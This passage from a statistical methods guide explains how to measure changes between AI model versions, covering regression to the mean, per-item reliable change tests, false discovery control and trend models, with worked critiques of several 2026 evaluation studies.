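An evaluator can also correct the slope without calculating δ², by measuring the baseline twice. Call the two baseline measurements A and B. Their errors are independent, so the evaluator can calculate change from A and use B to indicate which behaviours started high:

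split-sample slope = Cov(second score − A, B) / Cov(A, B)

The error in A lowers the measured change but is unrelated to B, so the numerator is βσ². The two baseline measurements share only the true score, so the denominator is σ² and the ratio is β. Economists call B an *instrument*, a variable related to the true value of a predictor but not to its measurement error. The change must be calculated from A alone, because using the average of A and B would put the error in B into both parts of the numerator and bring the bias back.

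For example, an evaluator can divide the 100 baseline prompts for each behaviour into two halves of 50 and use 100 fresh prompts in the second round. Each half has an error variance of 32, but the covariance between the halves is still 25. If β is −0.5, the numerator is −12.5 and the split-sample slope is −12.5/25 = −0.5. Regressing the change from A on B would give −12.5/57 = −0.22, which is too close to zero. That regression still works as a test, because its expected slope is zero when change does not depend on the baseline.

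The choice of halves is arbitrary, so the evaluator should swap A and B and average the two results. With 40 unchanged behaviours, the standard error is then about 0.29, compared with 0.25 for Blomqvist's correction with a known δ². If the old version is still available, the evaluator can run it on another 100 fresh prompts per behaviour and use the two full sets as A and B, which reduces the standard error to about 0.20. In small samples, the method has the same weakness as Blomqvist's correction, because Cov(A, B) can be close to zero.

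The two baseline measurements, A and B, should differ in the same ways as the two rounds do. If the second round uses fresh prompts, A and B must use different prompts. If it reuses the prompts and the evaluator cares only about those prompts, A and B should be two runs on the full set. If the second round uses fresh prompts but A and B are two runs on the same prompts, an unchanged model would show a slope of −0.27, the same false convergence as before.

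Evaluators often reuse their prompts but want to draw conclusions about all prompts of that kind. They can split the prompts into halves A and B, measure the change between rounds only on half A, and use the baseline score on half B as the instrument. The choice of prompts in one half is then independent of the choice in the other, so the slope describes the wider pool.

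## Which individual test items really changed?

A company that uses a language model to answer customers needs to know which requests a new version handles worse, and an average or a slope cannot show this. To find out, an evaluator has to judge each item separately, using far fewer answers than the whole test provides.

### Negative flips

A *negative flip* is an item that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) studied negative flips in image recognition and defined the negative flip rate as their share of all test items. It compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Both copies labelled 78.3% of the test images correctly, but their results differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those are negative flips, replacing one copy with the other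 gives a negative flip rate of 5.2% and no change in average accuracy. A classifier of this kind normally gives the same answer every time it sees an image, so these differences between the copies are real, though unintended.

Some papers calculate the rate differently. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the number of items the old version got right, which would turn Yan and colleagues' 5.2% into 6.6%. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) also proposes counting items where one wrong answer replaces another, because users may have learned to cope with the old mistake. Its training method reduced ordinary negative flips by up to 40%.

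Language models add noise to the count of changed items because their answers can vary between runs. If an unchanged model has probability p of getting an item right, it will be right in one run and wrong in the next with probability p(1−p), which is 25% when p is 0.5. This is also the item's prediction variance, so the expected negative flip rate between two runs of the same version equals the average prediction variance across items. In the earlier example of a model that answered 100 prompts four times, the prediction variance was 0.067, so between any two runs about seven prompts would go from pass to fail and about seven from fail to pass.

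Sheng and Lu avoided most of this noise by setting the temperature to zero, although a tiny change in a model's output probabilities can still flip an item. For five updates of small open models, they paired items that flipped with items that stayed right and measured how often the flipped item had the lower confidence score under the old version. Chance would give 50%. Depending on the update, the figure was 74% to 84% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro and 44% to 64% on the programming test HumanEval. Low confidence therefore explains some of the flips on the exam and few of those in code, although average confidence over a whole program may be a poor guide to whether the program works.

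### The reliable change index

Clinical psychologists face a similar problem when they ask whether one patient has improved. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, recommend the *reliable change index*:

index = (second score − first score) / S_diff

S_diff is the standard deviation that change scores would have if nobody had changed. When both scores have error variance δ², S_diff equals √(2δ²), where δ is the standard deviation of the observed scores times √(1 − reliability). An index above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change, because noise alone should produce a value outside those limits only 5% of the time.

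In Jacobson and Truax's example, a patient's score rises from 32.5 to 47.5 on a test with a standard deviation of 7.5 and a reliability of 0.80. The error δ is 3.35, S_diff is 4.74 and the index is 15/4.74 = 3.16, so the improvement is reliable. They separately ask whether the patient has recovered. If patients average 40 and healthy people 60, a score of 47.5 is still closer to the patients' average.

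For the 40 behaviours tested on 100 prompts each, δ is 4 percentage points and S_diff is 5.7, so a failure rate has to move by more than 11.1 points to count as reliable change. The index assumes that an unchanged unit has an expected change of zero, which is wrong for a unit chosen for its extreme score. An observed failure rate of 30% should fall to 26.1% through regression to the mean, even if the behaviour itself has not changed, and the chance that it falls by more than 11.1 points is about 8% instead of 2.5%. *Including Empirical Prior Information in the Reliable Change Index* (Chalmers and Campbell, 2025) mentions versions of the index that allow for regression to the mean.

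The index also depends on a good estimate of reliability. Ferrer-Urbina, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of false positive and false negative rates of two indices*, cite simulations in which the index flagged 5.0% to 34.3% of unchanged people as changed, even with normally distributed scores. They suggest that part of the excess comes from estimating reliability from how well the questions in one sitting agree, which tends to give a higher value than retesting. An evaluator who estimates δ from answers collected in one afternoon takes a similar risk if the provider's system varies from day to day.

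### Ten answers per question

Cacioli used this index to compare Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3. His 2,000 questions came from MMLU-Pro, 500 each from physics, law, psychology and economics. Each model answered every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7. He classed 21% of the questions as reliably changed for Llama and 28% for Qwen, counting both gains and losses, although the average scores rose by only 1.6 and 2.8 points.

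For the Llama pair, S_diff was 0.085 and the threshold 0.167. Scores out of ten move in steps of 0.1, so a change of two answers was enough. The threshold for the Qwen pair, 0.107, also required two answers. The table gives the chance that an unchanged question would differ by at least two or three answers between two sets of ten:

| True probability of a correct answer | Differs by 2 or more | Differs by 3 or more |
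|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 26% |
| 0.8 (or 0.2) | 39% | 16% |
| 0.9 (or 0.1) | 24% | 6% |
| 0.99 (or 0.01) | 1% | below 0.1% |

The index is meant to keep this chance at 5%, which would require a difference of five answers at a probability of 0.5. The threshold is too low because it uses one S_diff for all questions, and many are so easy or so hard that their scores hardly vary. Chalmers and Campbell describe the same weakness in psychological tests, where a constant S_diff is too strict at the ends of the scale and too lenient in the middle. Cacioli reports that using a separate S_diff for each difficulty level flagged even more questions. That could happen if he used the overall reliability for every level, because scores vary less within a level and the reliability there is lower.

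His counts for Llama also disagree. The 21% corresponds to 426 questions, but after he drops questions that were uninformative for both versions, the percentages add up to 591, even though dropping questions cannot increase the number that changed. A likely explanation is that he recalculated the noise for the smaller set, so that one threshold was just above 0.2 and required three answers while the other required two.

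Noise can explain only part of either count. Llama 3 averaged 37%, so a single answer has a variance of 0.37 × 0.63 = 0.233. Cacioli gives a reliability of 0.78 for single answers, which leaves 22% of that variance, or about 0.05, as prediction variance. If Llama 3 had not changed, noise alone would have moved roughly 200 to 280 questions by two or more answers, and 70 to 110 by three or more, depending on how the noise is spread over the questions. Cacioli observed 591 and 426, if the explanation of the two counts is right. More than half of the flagged questions therefore really changed, but the index cannot identify which ones.

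### A shuffle that tests only direction

Cacioli checked his results against a *permutation null*, which shows what the analysis would find if the versions did not differ. He shuffled the version labels at random many times and repeated the analysis each time. For Llama, 95% of the shuffles gave at most 229 improved questions, while the real labels gave 321.

The figure of 229 matches what coin tosses would give. If someone tossed a coin for each of 426 questions, they would get 213 heads on average and at most about 229 in 95% of attempts. For Qwen, with 560 changed questions, the same calculation gives 299, the limit Cacioli reports. He calls the shuffles "block-level", so they probably swapped all ten answers to a question together. Such a swap reverses the direction of a change but not its size, so every shuffled data set contains as many changed questions as the real one.

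The comparison therefore tests whether gains outnumber losses, and cannot show whether noise produced them. If every question had truly changed, half for the better and half for the worse, neither the number of gains nor the number of losses would normally exceed its limit. The 254 Qwen losses could therefore be real even though they fell below the limit of 299. To test for noise, a shuffle has to pool the 20 answers to each question and divide them at random between the two versions. The comparison also seems to set the 321 improvements from the larger count against a limit from the smaller one, in which only 220 questions improved.

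### Questions that start at zero or one

Among the Llama questions that Cacioli kept, 454 had a first score of 0.2 or less. Of these, 163 improved reliably and none got worse. Another 187 had a first score of 0.8 or more, and 105 of them got worse and none improved. He attributes the pattern to regression towards the middle, since a question with a score near zero has little room to fall.

His rule for dropping questions makes the pattern stronger. He left out questions that scored exactly 0 or 1 in both versions because they showed no detectable change. Llama 3 had 1,430 questions at 0 or 1 in the first version, and he dropped 1,048 of them. The other 382 stayed only because their second score was different, so all of them had to move away from their extreme. They make up 40% of the 952 Llama questions he kept, and the corresponding share for Qwen is 56%.

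For example, suppose a model has a 5% chance of answering each of 100 hard questions correctly in both rounds. About 60 questions will score zero in the first round. About 36 will score zero in both rounds, so the rule drops them. The other 24 that started at zero will rise by an average of 12.5 points, although the model hasn't changed. Without the rule, the 60 would rise by an average of 5 points, which is ordinary regression to the mean.

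*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes this kind of circular analysis in neuroscience. Researchers group neurons by their activity before a treatment, calculate change from those same measurements, and find that the quiet neurons became more active.

The split-sample method used to correct slopes also works here. An evaluator can sort the questions by their first five baseline answers and measure the change from the other five to the second round. Errors in the answers used for sorting then don't affect the measured change. In the example, about 77 of the 100 hard questions would score zero on the first five answers. Those 77 would average 5% on the other five, the same as in the second round, so the expected change is zero. Any rule for dropping questions should also use only the sorting half. Using five answers for each step makes the sorting coarser and the estimate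 of change noisier, so the evaluator should swap the halves and average the two results.

Cacioli argues that regression cannot explain why Llama 3.1 got worse in physics and Qwen 3 in law, since regression should affect every subject alike. Noise produces about as many gains as losses in any complete set of questions, so a clear surplus of losses in one subject would be good evidence of a real decline. Llama had 0.66 gains for each loss in physics. If physics contained a quarter of the 591 changed questions, Llama had about 59 gains and 89 losses there, which chance would seldom produce in a single subject. Qwen's ratio of 0.80 in law would mean about 62 gains and 78 losses, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

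### Fifty answers per item

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, collected more answers and used a stricter test. They ran each of 900 items 50 times per model on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The items came from SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge), Omni-MATH hard (olympiad mathematics) and IFBench (following exact instructions).

For each item and pair of versions they ran a *Fisher exact test*. It takes the total number of correct answers as given and calculates how often a random division of the 100 answers into two groups of 50 would be at least as lopsided as the real one. The result is the item's p-value. With 500 items, accepting every p-value up to 5% could produce as many as 25 false changes, so Xu and Wu controlled the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false changes among those they accept. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this in three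 steps:

1. Rank the m items from the smallest p-value to the largest.
2. Find the last item whose p-value is no larger than 5% × rank / m.
3. Accept that item and all those ranked before it.

Xu and Wu also required the share of correct answers to change by at least 20 percentage points. This minimum matters mainly for items that start near 0% or 100% correct, where smaller changes can be significant, such as a fall from 50 correct answers out of 50 to 42 (16 points). An item that starts at 25 correct answers has to gain about 15 (30 points) to pass the significance test on SuperGPQA, so it would meet the minimum anyway.

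| Upgrade and test | Change in average | Items improved | Items worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5, SuperGPQA | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5, Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5, IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol, SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol, Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol, IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

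In each comparison, including the direct upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, between 12% and 24% of the items changed reliably. These shares are not estimates for tests in general, because Xu and Wu tried out eleven tests and chose those with many items that the models got right only some of the time. MMLU-Pro, the source Cacioli used, failed this screening because only 2 of 30 sampled items qualified.

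Xu and Wu's permutation null tests for noise, because it pools each item's answers before dividing them at random. In every comparison, at least 95% of the shuffles produced no reliable changes. That result is nearly automatic, since the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure accepts one or more changes in at most about 5% of attempts when no item has changed. It confirms that the procedure works as designed, but it does not establish Xu and Wu's conclusion that all the changes they found lie above the noise. Up to about 5% of the 457 changes they accepted, or about 23, could still be false.

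Over two weeks, Xu and Wu finished testing each model before starting the next. A temporary fault in OpenAI's service while they were testing one model would therefore look like a difference between versions. Alternating between the models throughout the two weeks would have prevented this.

A reliable change in an item's score may not last. On Omni-MATH hard, 23% of the items changed in the first upgrade and 24% in the second, but only 15% differed between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so many items must have changed and then changed back. With 50 answers per item, the standard error of an item's score is at most 7 points, so noise is unlikely to explain most of these reversals. Yan and colleagues' two classifiers suggest another cause, since retraining a model can change which items it gets wrong without making it better or worse overall.

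### What one or two answers can show

Xu and Wu also drew one of the 50 answers at random for each item and version. A test that compares one answer with one other can never reach significance, so none of the 457 reliable changes was significant in this comparison. The raw flips are more informative. There were 396 across all comparisons, and 207 of them matched a reliable change in the same direction. Of the 175 negative flips, 87 were on items that had reliably got worse and 8 were on items that had reliably improved. The single answers did not flip for 232 of the 457 reliable changes.

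Cacioli made a similar comparison for Llama, using answers at temperature zero. These answers missed 42% of the questions his index had flagged, and 25% of the flips they showed were on questions the index had classified as unchanged. The index probably flagged some of the missed questions by mistake, so 42% may be too high.

He recommends at least three answers per question, because three give a reliability of 0.90. That is enough to rank questions that range from hopeless to trivial, but too few to show that any single question changed, since even a change from no correct answers to three out of three has a Fisher p-value of 10%.

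The number of answers needed also depends on how many items changed. Suppose an evaluator tests one behaviour on 100 prompts and only one prompt has changed. Its p-value must be at most 5%/100 = 0.05%. With ten answers per version, a prompt that never failed before would have to fail nine times. With 50 answers per version, 12 failures would be enough. If 20 prompts have changed, the limit rises to 1% for the one with the largest p-value, and seven failures in ten are enough.

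Two runs of each version can show how much the items changed in total, though not which ones. If p₁ and p₂ are an item's probabilities of a correct answer in the old and new versions, then on average over the items

disagreement between versions − disagreement within versions = average of (p₂ − p₁)²

The first term is the share of items on which a run of the old version and a run of the new one give different results. The second is the same share for two runs of one version, averaged over the two versions. For example, if two runs of the same version differ on 13% of 100 items, for each version, and runs of different versions differ on 20%, the average squared change in the probability of passing is 0.07. That could come from 7 items that went from always passing to always failing, or the reverse, or from 28 items whose probability of passing moved by 50 percentage points.

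## How is a trend estimated over many versions?

Comparing two versions of an AI model shows what one update changed. To estimate a longer trend in a behaviour, an evaluator needs scores from many versions and a statistical model that separates the trend from the scatter around it. Statistical models differ in what they treat as scatter, so fitting different ones to the same scores can produce different trends.

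### A straight line for one family

The simplest model is a line:

score = a + b × t + e

Here t is the version number, b is the average change per version and e is everything else, including measurement error and real ups and downs. The precision of the slope is

standard error of b = s / √(sum of (t − average t)²)

where s is the typical distance of the scores from the line. For five equally spaced versions, the sum is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10. If s is 4 points, the standard error is 4/√10, or about 1.3 points per version.

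The evaluator also has to estimate s from the same five scores. Fitting the line uses up two of them, which leaves three *degrees of freedom*. Because s is estimated from so little information, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors either way, or 4.0 points per version, instead of 1.96 standard errors. A failure rate would have to fall by about 16 points between the first version and the fifth for the trend to be statistically significant.

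| Versions | Standard error of the slope | Degrees of freedom | Smallest significant slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8 points | 1 | 36 points per version |
| 5 | 1.3 | 3 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 0.3 | 10 | 0.7 |

Using more prompts reduces measurement error but not the scatter of the true scores around the line. With 100 prompts and a 20% failure rate, measurement error alone gives a spread of 4 points. If the true scores also lie 3 points from the line on average, s is 5. Using 400 prompts reduces s to 3.6, but no number of prompts can bring it below 3.

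Fitting a straight line assumes that each update changes the score by the same amount on average, that the errors are independent and that the scatter stays constant. A failure rate cannot fall in a straight line indefinitely, because it cannot go below zero, so analysts often fit the line to the logarithm of the odds instead. The scatter can also change between versions. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a study of the probabilities that models give for that risk, the precision of the answers around the trend rose by a factor of 2.43 per year, which means their standard deviation fell by about a third per year. A line that weights all versions equally would give the older, more scattered models too much influence.

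### Several families with one slope

A *fixed-effects model* gives each family f its own level and all families the same slope:

score = a_f + b × t + e

It compares each version only with others in its family, so lasting differences between families cannot look like a trend. Such differences seem to exist. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models and found that refusals and harmful answers varied less within families than between them. Llama models refused many harmless prompts in every generation, while Qwen models refused few. The statistical test was inconclusive, with p-values of 7% and 14%. Those values match a comparison of two families with three generations each. Six versions are a small sample, even though the study contains more than seven million answers.

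The scores Fan and colleagues published for four open families illustrate how the model works. The table shows average scores across their five benchmarks, and higher is better.

| Family | First generation | Second | Third | Slope per generation | Slope after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 47.7% | 54.9% | 62.2% | +7.3 | +5.4 |
| Qwen | 55.8% | 61.2% | 49.5% | −3.2 | −1.1 |
| Mistral | 58.9% | 58.0% | 61.3% | +1.2 | +1.6 |
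| Gemma | 51.8% | 52.6% | 59.8% | +4.0 | +3.4 |

The shared slope is the average of the four family slopes, +2.3 points per generation. Estimating four family levels and one slope from twelve scores leaves seven degrees of freedom, and the standard error is 1.8 points. The 95% interval runs from −1.9 to +6.5, so the data are compatible with no overall trend. The shared-slope model fails if families move in different directions, as Yi and Qwen appear to do.

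### A slope for each family

A *mixed model* lets both the level and the slope vary:

score = (a + a_f) + (b + b_f) × t + e

The model treats a_f and b_f, each family's departures from the average level and slope, as random draws from bell curves centred on zero. It estimates how wide those curves are and then shrinks each family's slope towards the average, just as shrinkage moves an extreme score towards the group mean.

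In the example, scores lie about 3.8 points from their family's line. A slope fitted to three versions therefore has an error variance of 3.8²/2 = 7.3. The four observed slopes have a variance of 19.5, which leaves 12.2 for real differences. The reliability of the slopes is therefore 12.2/19.5 = 0.63. Yi's slope shrinks from +7.3 to +5.4 and Qwen's from −3.2 to −1.1.

In the mixed model, the average slope is still +2.3, but its 95% interval widens to between −4.7 and +9.4. The interval is wider because it describes families in general, of which these four are a small sample, whereas the fixed-effects interval describes only these four. The differences between the four slopes are not statistically significant.

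In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot. Their mixed model predicted the rate of ethical violations from release date and size, with a random level for each model family. The estimated variance between families was near zero, but with only four families, such an estimate can easily arise by chance.

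Treating family levels as random also assumes that a family's level is unrelated to its release dates. If newer families start out safer, the slope for release date combines that advantage with improvement within each family. Adding each family's average release date as another predictor separates the two.

The bell curve can also fit the slopes poorly. In *HelpBench* (2026), a test of advice on privacy, safety and security, the changes between versions ranged from −3% to +2%, except for Qwen, which improved by 16%. A family like Qwen raises the average slope and makes all the others look more variable than they are. Every change was statistically significant, but the significance test accounts for luck in the questions and doesn't predict how the next family will change.

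### The previous score as a predictor

Developers often build a version from the one before it, so an evaluator may want to include the previous score:

score = a_f + ρ × previous score + e

The coefficient ρ is the share of a score's distance from its family's usual level that carries over from one version to the next. The economist Stephen Nickell showed in 1981 that fixed-effects estimates of ρ are too low in short panels, however many families they contain. The table gives the expected estimate for a very large number of families when the true ρ is 0.6 and the scores contain no measurement error.

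| Rounds | Expected estimate of ρ |
|---|---|
| 3 | −0.20 |
| 5 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.51 |

With three rounds, removing each family's level amounts to regressing the change from round 2 to round 3 on the change from round 1 to round 2. Anything unusual in round 2 raises one change and lowers the other, which makes the two negatively related. Measurement error in the baseline distorts the crude slope in the same way. Adding the running example's noise (σ² = 25, δ² = 16) lowers the three-round estimate from −0.20 to −0.38.

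Leaving out the family levels causes the opposite error, because lasting differences between families then look like persistence. In the earlier example of two developers with steady failure rates of 10% and 20%, the shared slope was 0.8 instead of 0.6.

The usual remedy is to use the round 1 score as an instrument. The evaluator uses it to predict the change from round 1 to round 2, then relates only the predicted part to the next change. This recovers ρ when scores are exact. With the noise in the running example, it gives 0.23 instead of 0.6, because the error in the round 1 score is also part of the change it predicts. The evaluator can avoid this problem by using a round 1 score from a separate set of prompts, as in the split-sample method, or a score from a round before round 1.

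### Separating drift from noise

A *state-space model* has one equation for the true score and another for the measurement:

true score = previous true score + d + w

observed score = true score + e

The drift d is the average change per version. The term w, with variance q, is a real change that later versions inherit, while e, with variance δ², is measurement error that affects only one score. A straight-line model does not include w.

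The usual way to fit the model is the *Kalman filter*. For each new version it predicts a true score, then moves that prediction part of the way towards the observed score. The size of the move is

weight = P/(P + δ²)

where P is the variance of the prediction's error. The formula resembles reliability, but the score shrinks towards its own predicted path instead of the average of a group. If δ is 4 points and inherited changes have a standard deviation of 3 points, the weight settles at 0.52. When the filter predicts a failure rate of 20% and the evaluator observes 12%, the estimate is 15.8%. If inherited changes have a standard deviation of only 1 point, the weight is 0.22 and the estimate is 18.2%.

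The scores contain some information about δ² and q. An error that raises one score increases the change before it and reduces the change after it, so neighbouring changes have a covariance of −δ². Inherited changes don't contribute to this covariance. But five versions provide only three pairs of neighbouring changes, far too few to estimate a covariance, so the evaluator should measure δ² by rerunning one version and supply it to the statistical model.

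Ignoring inherited changes makes the slope of a fitted line look more certain than it is. Suppose there is no drift, δ is 4 points and inherited changes have a standard deviation of 3 points. The slope of a line through five versions then has a standard deviation of 2.0 points, but the usual formula gives a standard error of about 1.4. The gap grows as the series gets longer, so a long series can show a highly significant trend when only random steps have accumulated.

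The state-space model also has weaknesses. It spreads a sudden jump over several versions if most other steps are small, and it assumes that errors in different scores are independent. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance*, report daily and weekly cycles in the results of one GPT-4o snapshot with a fixed prompt and settings. Versions tested in the same hour may therefore share an error. If each round includes only the newest version, the evaluator cannot distinguish that error from a change in the model, so each round should also include at least one older version.

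### Uneven panels

In real panels, the time between versions varies. The second and third Yi models in Fan and colleagues' panel, with 6 and 9 billion parameters, came out at the same time, so the 7.3-point difference between them cannot be progress over time. The gaps between Gemma versions were about four and nine months.

Using release date instead of version number gives a shared slope of 0.55 points per month. Gemma now supplies just over half of the information about the slope, up from a quarter, because its versions cover the longest period. Version number suits a company that wants to know what a typical upgrade does, and release date suits a forecast for next year. In a state-space model, the variance q can grow with the time since the last version. *Bayesian analysis of dynamic item response models in educational testing* (2013) describes such a model for students who take tests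 at irregular intervals.

*Retired models* can create a trend in a simple average. Suppose four families have constant failure rates of 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%. If the worst one is retired, the average falls from 17.5% to 15% although no family has improved. The slope from a fixed-effects model would correctly be zero. The evaluator should keep the retired family's earlier scores. A mixed model fitted to all the scores remains valid if the decision to retire a family depended only on scores in the data. It can be wrong if the provider acted on something else, such as customer complaints.

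*New entrants* change the average in the same way. A family with only one version adds nothing to a fixed-effects slope, because it has no earlier version for comparison. It does affect the slope in a model with random levels, which brings back the problem of newer families that start out safer.

*Versions that share a base model* tend to have correlated scores, as do questions that share a text. Nakao and Takemoto's 72 models include 14 medical models, each made by training a general model further on medical data. They compared each medical model with its base model and found no significant overall improvement in safety. Treating models with a shared base as independent would exaggerate the evidence for a trend. If the scores of a base model and three descendants correlate at 0.8, the four provide about as much information about the average as 1.2 unrelated models. Including a random intercept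 for each base model in the trend regression accounts for this correlation. Descendants also have later release dates than the base model that determines most of their behaviour, so the base model's date may predict their scores better.

### One ability per version

An average can hide items that move in opposite directions, and some trend models cannot represent such movements at all. Xu and Wu describe an anonymous manuscript from 2026, *Longitudinal evaluation of large language models*, that follows 18 GPT models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. It uses a dynamic *item response model*, an extension of the Rasch model in which ability changes over time. In the standard form, version v answers item i correctly with probability

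p = logistic(c_i × (θ_v − b_i))

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. θ_v is the version's ability, b_i is the item's difficulty, and the positive number c_i measures how sharply the item separates more able models from less able ones.

A new version changes only θ_v. If ability rises, θ_v − b_i rises for every item, and so does every probability. For example, if ability goes from 0 to 0.5 and c_i is 1, an easy item might go from 88% to 92%, a medium one from 50% to 62% and a hard one from 5% to 8%. Under this formula, the size of the change depends on the item, but all the changes have the same sign.

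Xu and Wu measured both reliable gains and reliable losses in every comparison, which contradicts that restriction. They report that the manuscript acknowledges the limitation and refers readers interested in mixed directions to the observed flips. However, the manuscript has only one answer per item and version, so a flip may be noise.

Estimating a separate ability for each subject would allow knowledge to rise while mathematics falls, but all items within a subject would still move together. Estimating a separate change for each item requires repeated answers to each one. Adding parameters is also risky with so few models. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn that AI benchmarks tend to have few models, many items and abilities that lie close together, unlike the human exams for which psychologists designed these methods.

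### A two-phase study of harmful answers

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) compares two generations of four commercial model families. Twenty-six specialists wrote 726 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, in 363 pairs of one prompt with an image and one without. All eight models received the same prompts. Human annotators rated each answer from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), producing 82,256 ratings. Ford and colleagues conclude that the two safest families, Claude and GPT, became more vulnerable, while Pixtral and Qwen improved.

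Their paper gives two conflicting sets of attack success rates for the first phase. In the results section, GPT-4o's rates are 6.7% with images and 4.3% without. GPT-5's rates of about 27% and 26% would be more than 20 points higher, but the same section reports changes of +18 points with images and −4 without. Appendix D.1 gives GPT-4o rates of 9% and 30%, which fit those changes, and the appendix's overall rates fit the reported changes for the other model families too. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), the report on the first phase, gives GPT-4o the same overall rate as the appendix, 19%. The first-phase rates in the results section are therefore probably mistakes.

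The counts of individual ratings show that the attack success rate is the share of ratings of "mildly harmful" or worse. Rates calculated from these counts match the appendix except for Claude Sonnet 3.5, whose rate is 10.7% instead of 9%, so Claude's increase is about 8.5 points instead of 10.

| Family | Mildly harmful or worse | Moderately harmful or worse | Default refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
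| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 19.2% → 26.6% | 15.2% → 12.7% | 62.8% → 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5 | 10.7% → 19.1% | 5.7% → 8.2% | 12.9% → 1.4% |
| Pixtral 12B to Pixtral Large | 62.4% → 54.9% | 53.4% → 43.4% | 2.1% → 0.8% |
| Qwen VL Plus to Qwen Omni | 38.6% → 33.9% | 30.9% → 26.9% | 31.1% → 40.0% |

For GPT, the direction of the trend depends on the threshold for harm. The share of answers rated "mildly harmful" rose from 4.0% to 13.9%, while more serious harm became rarer. GPT-5 also almost stopped giving standard refusals. Ford and colleagues attribute Claude's low rates to frequent refusals, but in their counts GPT-4o and both Qwen models refused far more often.

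They analysed the ratings with an *ordinal mixed model*:

log odds of a rating above k = model + prompt type + annotator's age and gender + prompt effect + annotator effect − threshold k

The random effects allow for differences in how much harm prompts provoke and how severely annotators judge. The thresholds allow for unequal gaps between the five ratings. But the analysis assumes that replacing one AI model with another shifts the log odds by the same amount at every threshold, just as a single ability moves every item in the same direction. The GPT results don't fit this assumption, because the odds of at least mild harm rose by half while the odds of at least moderate harm fell by a fifth. Ford and colleagues also note that the fitting procedure for one of their statistical models did not fully converge.

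Luck in the prompts and answers is very unlikely to explain why the safe families got worse and Pixtral improved. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern if the first scores were noisy enough. The slope of change on first score across the four families is −0.34. The first scores have a standard deviation of 23 points, so noise alone would produce that slope only if each score had an error of about 13 points. Even if each of the 363 pairs of prompts counted as a single yes-or-no result, the errors would be at most 2.5 points and the expected slope about −0.01. The average change of GPT and Claude differs from that of Pixtral and Qwen by 14 points, with a standard error of 3.3 points on the same cautious assumption.

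The change of annotators is a more serious concern, because 17 people rated the first phase and 12 different people rated the second. Annotators' severity had a standard deviation of 0.60 on the log-odds scale, so the averages of two such groups would typically differ by about 0.23. This matches the standard errors of 0.23 to 0.24 for comparisons with GPT-4o across phases, compared with about 0.06 within the first phase. Averaged over both prompt types, the estimated changes are +0.7 for Claude, +0.4 for GPT, −0.3 for Qwen and −0.6 for Pixtral. A difference in severity could explain either the GPT or the Qwen change, but not both, because it would move all four families in the same direction.

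A second group that was worse at telling harmful answers from harmless ones could have produced the whole pattern, because its mistakes would raise low rates and lower high ones. The standard deviation of the four rates fell from 23 to 15 points, but either these mistakes or real convergence could explain that. If the second group also rated a sample of the stored first-phase answers, comparing its ratings with the original ones would show which explanation is right.

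Even if all four changes are real, they are weak evidence that safe families generally get worse. If each family were equally likely to rise or fall, the two safest would rise and the other two fall one time in 16. Pixtral Large is also bigger than Pixtral 12B, and Qwen Omni is a different kind of product from Qwen VL Plus, so those changes may not reflect what happens when a developer updates the same product. The study has only two versions per family, which is too few to estimate a trend within any of them.

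### The choice of period

With a longer series, the analyst must choose where to start the trend. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR fitted exponential growth, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, to each of three periods. The last column shows what the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would become after one year at each rate.

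| Data since | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 92 hours |

The forecasts differ by a factor of almost five. Growth may really have accelerated, in which case a single line through the whole series has too low a slope for recent years. But slopes estimated over short periods are also less precise. If models appear at a steady rate and scatter equally around the line, the slope's standard error is about 6.5 times as large over two years as over seven. An analyst who tries several starting dates and reports the steepest slope will exaggerate the trend, much as a record score exaggerates ability. It is safer to choose the starting date in advance or to report results for several dates, as METR did.

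Later estimates are closer to the middle row. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave a doubling time of 4.2 months, or about 128 days, for the stricter horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gave roughly four months.

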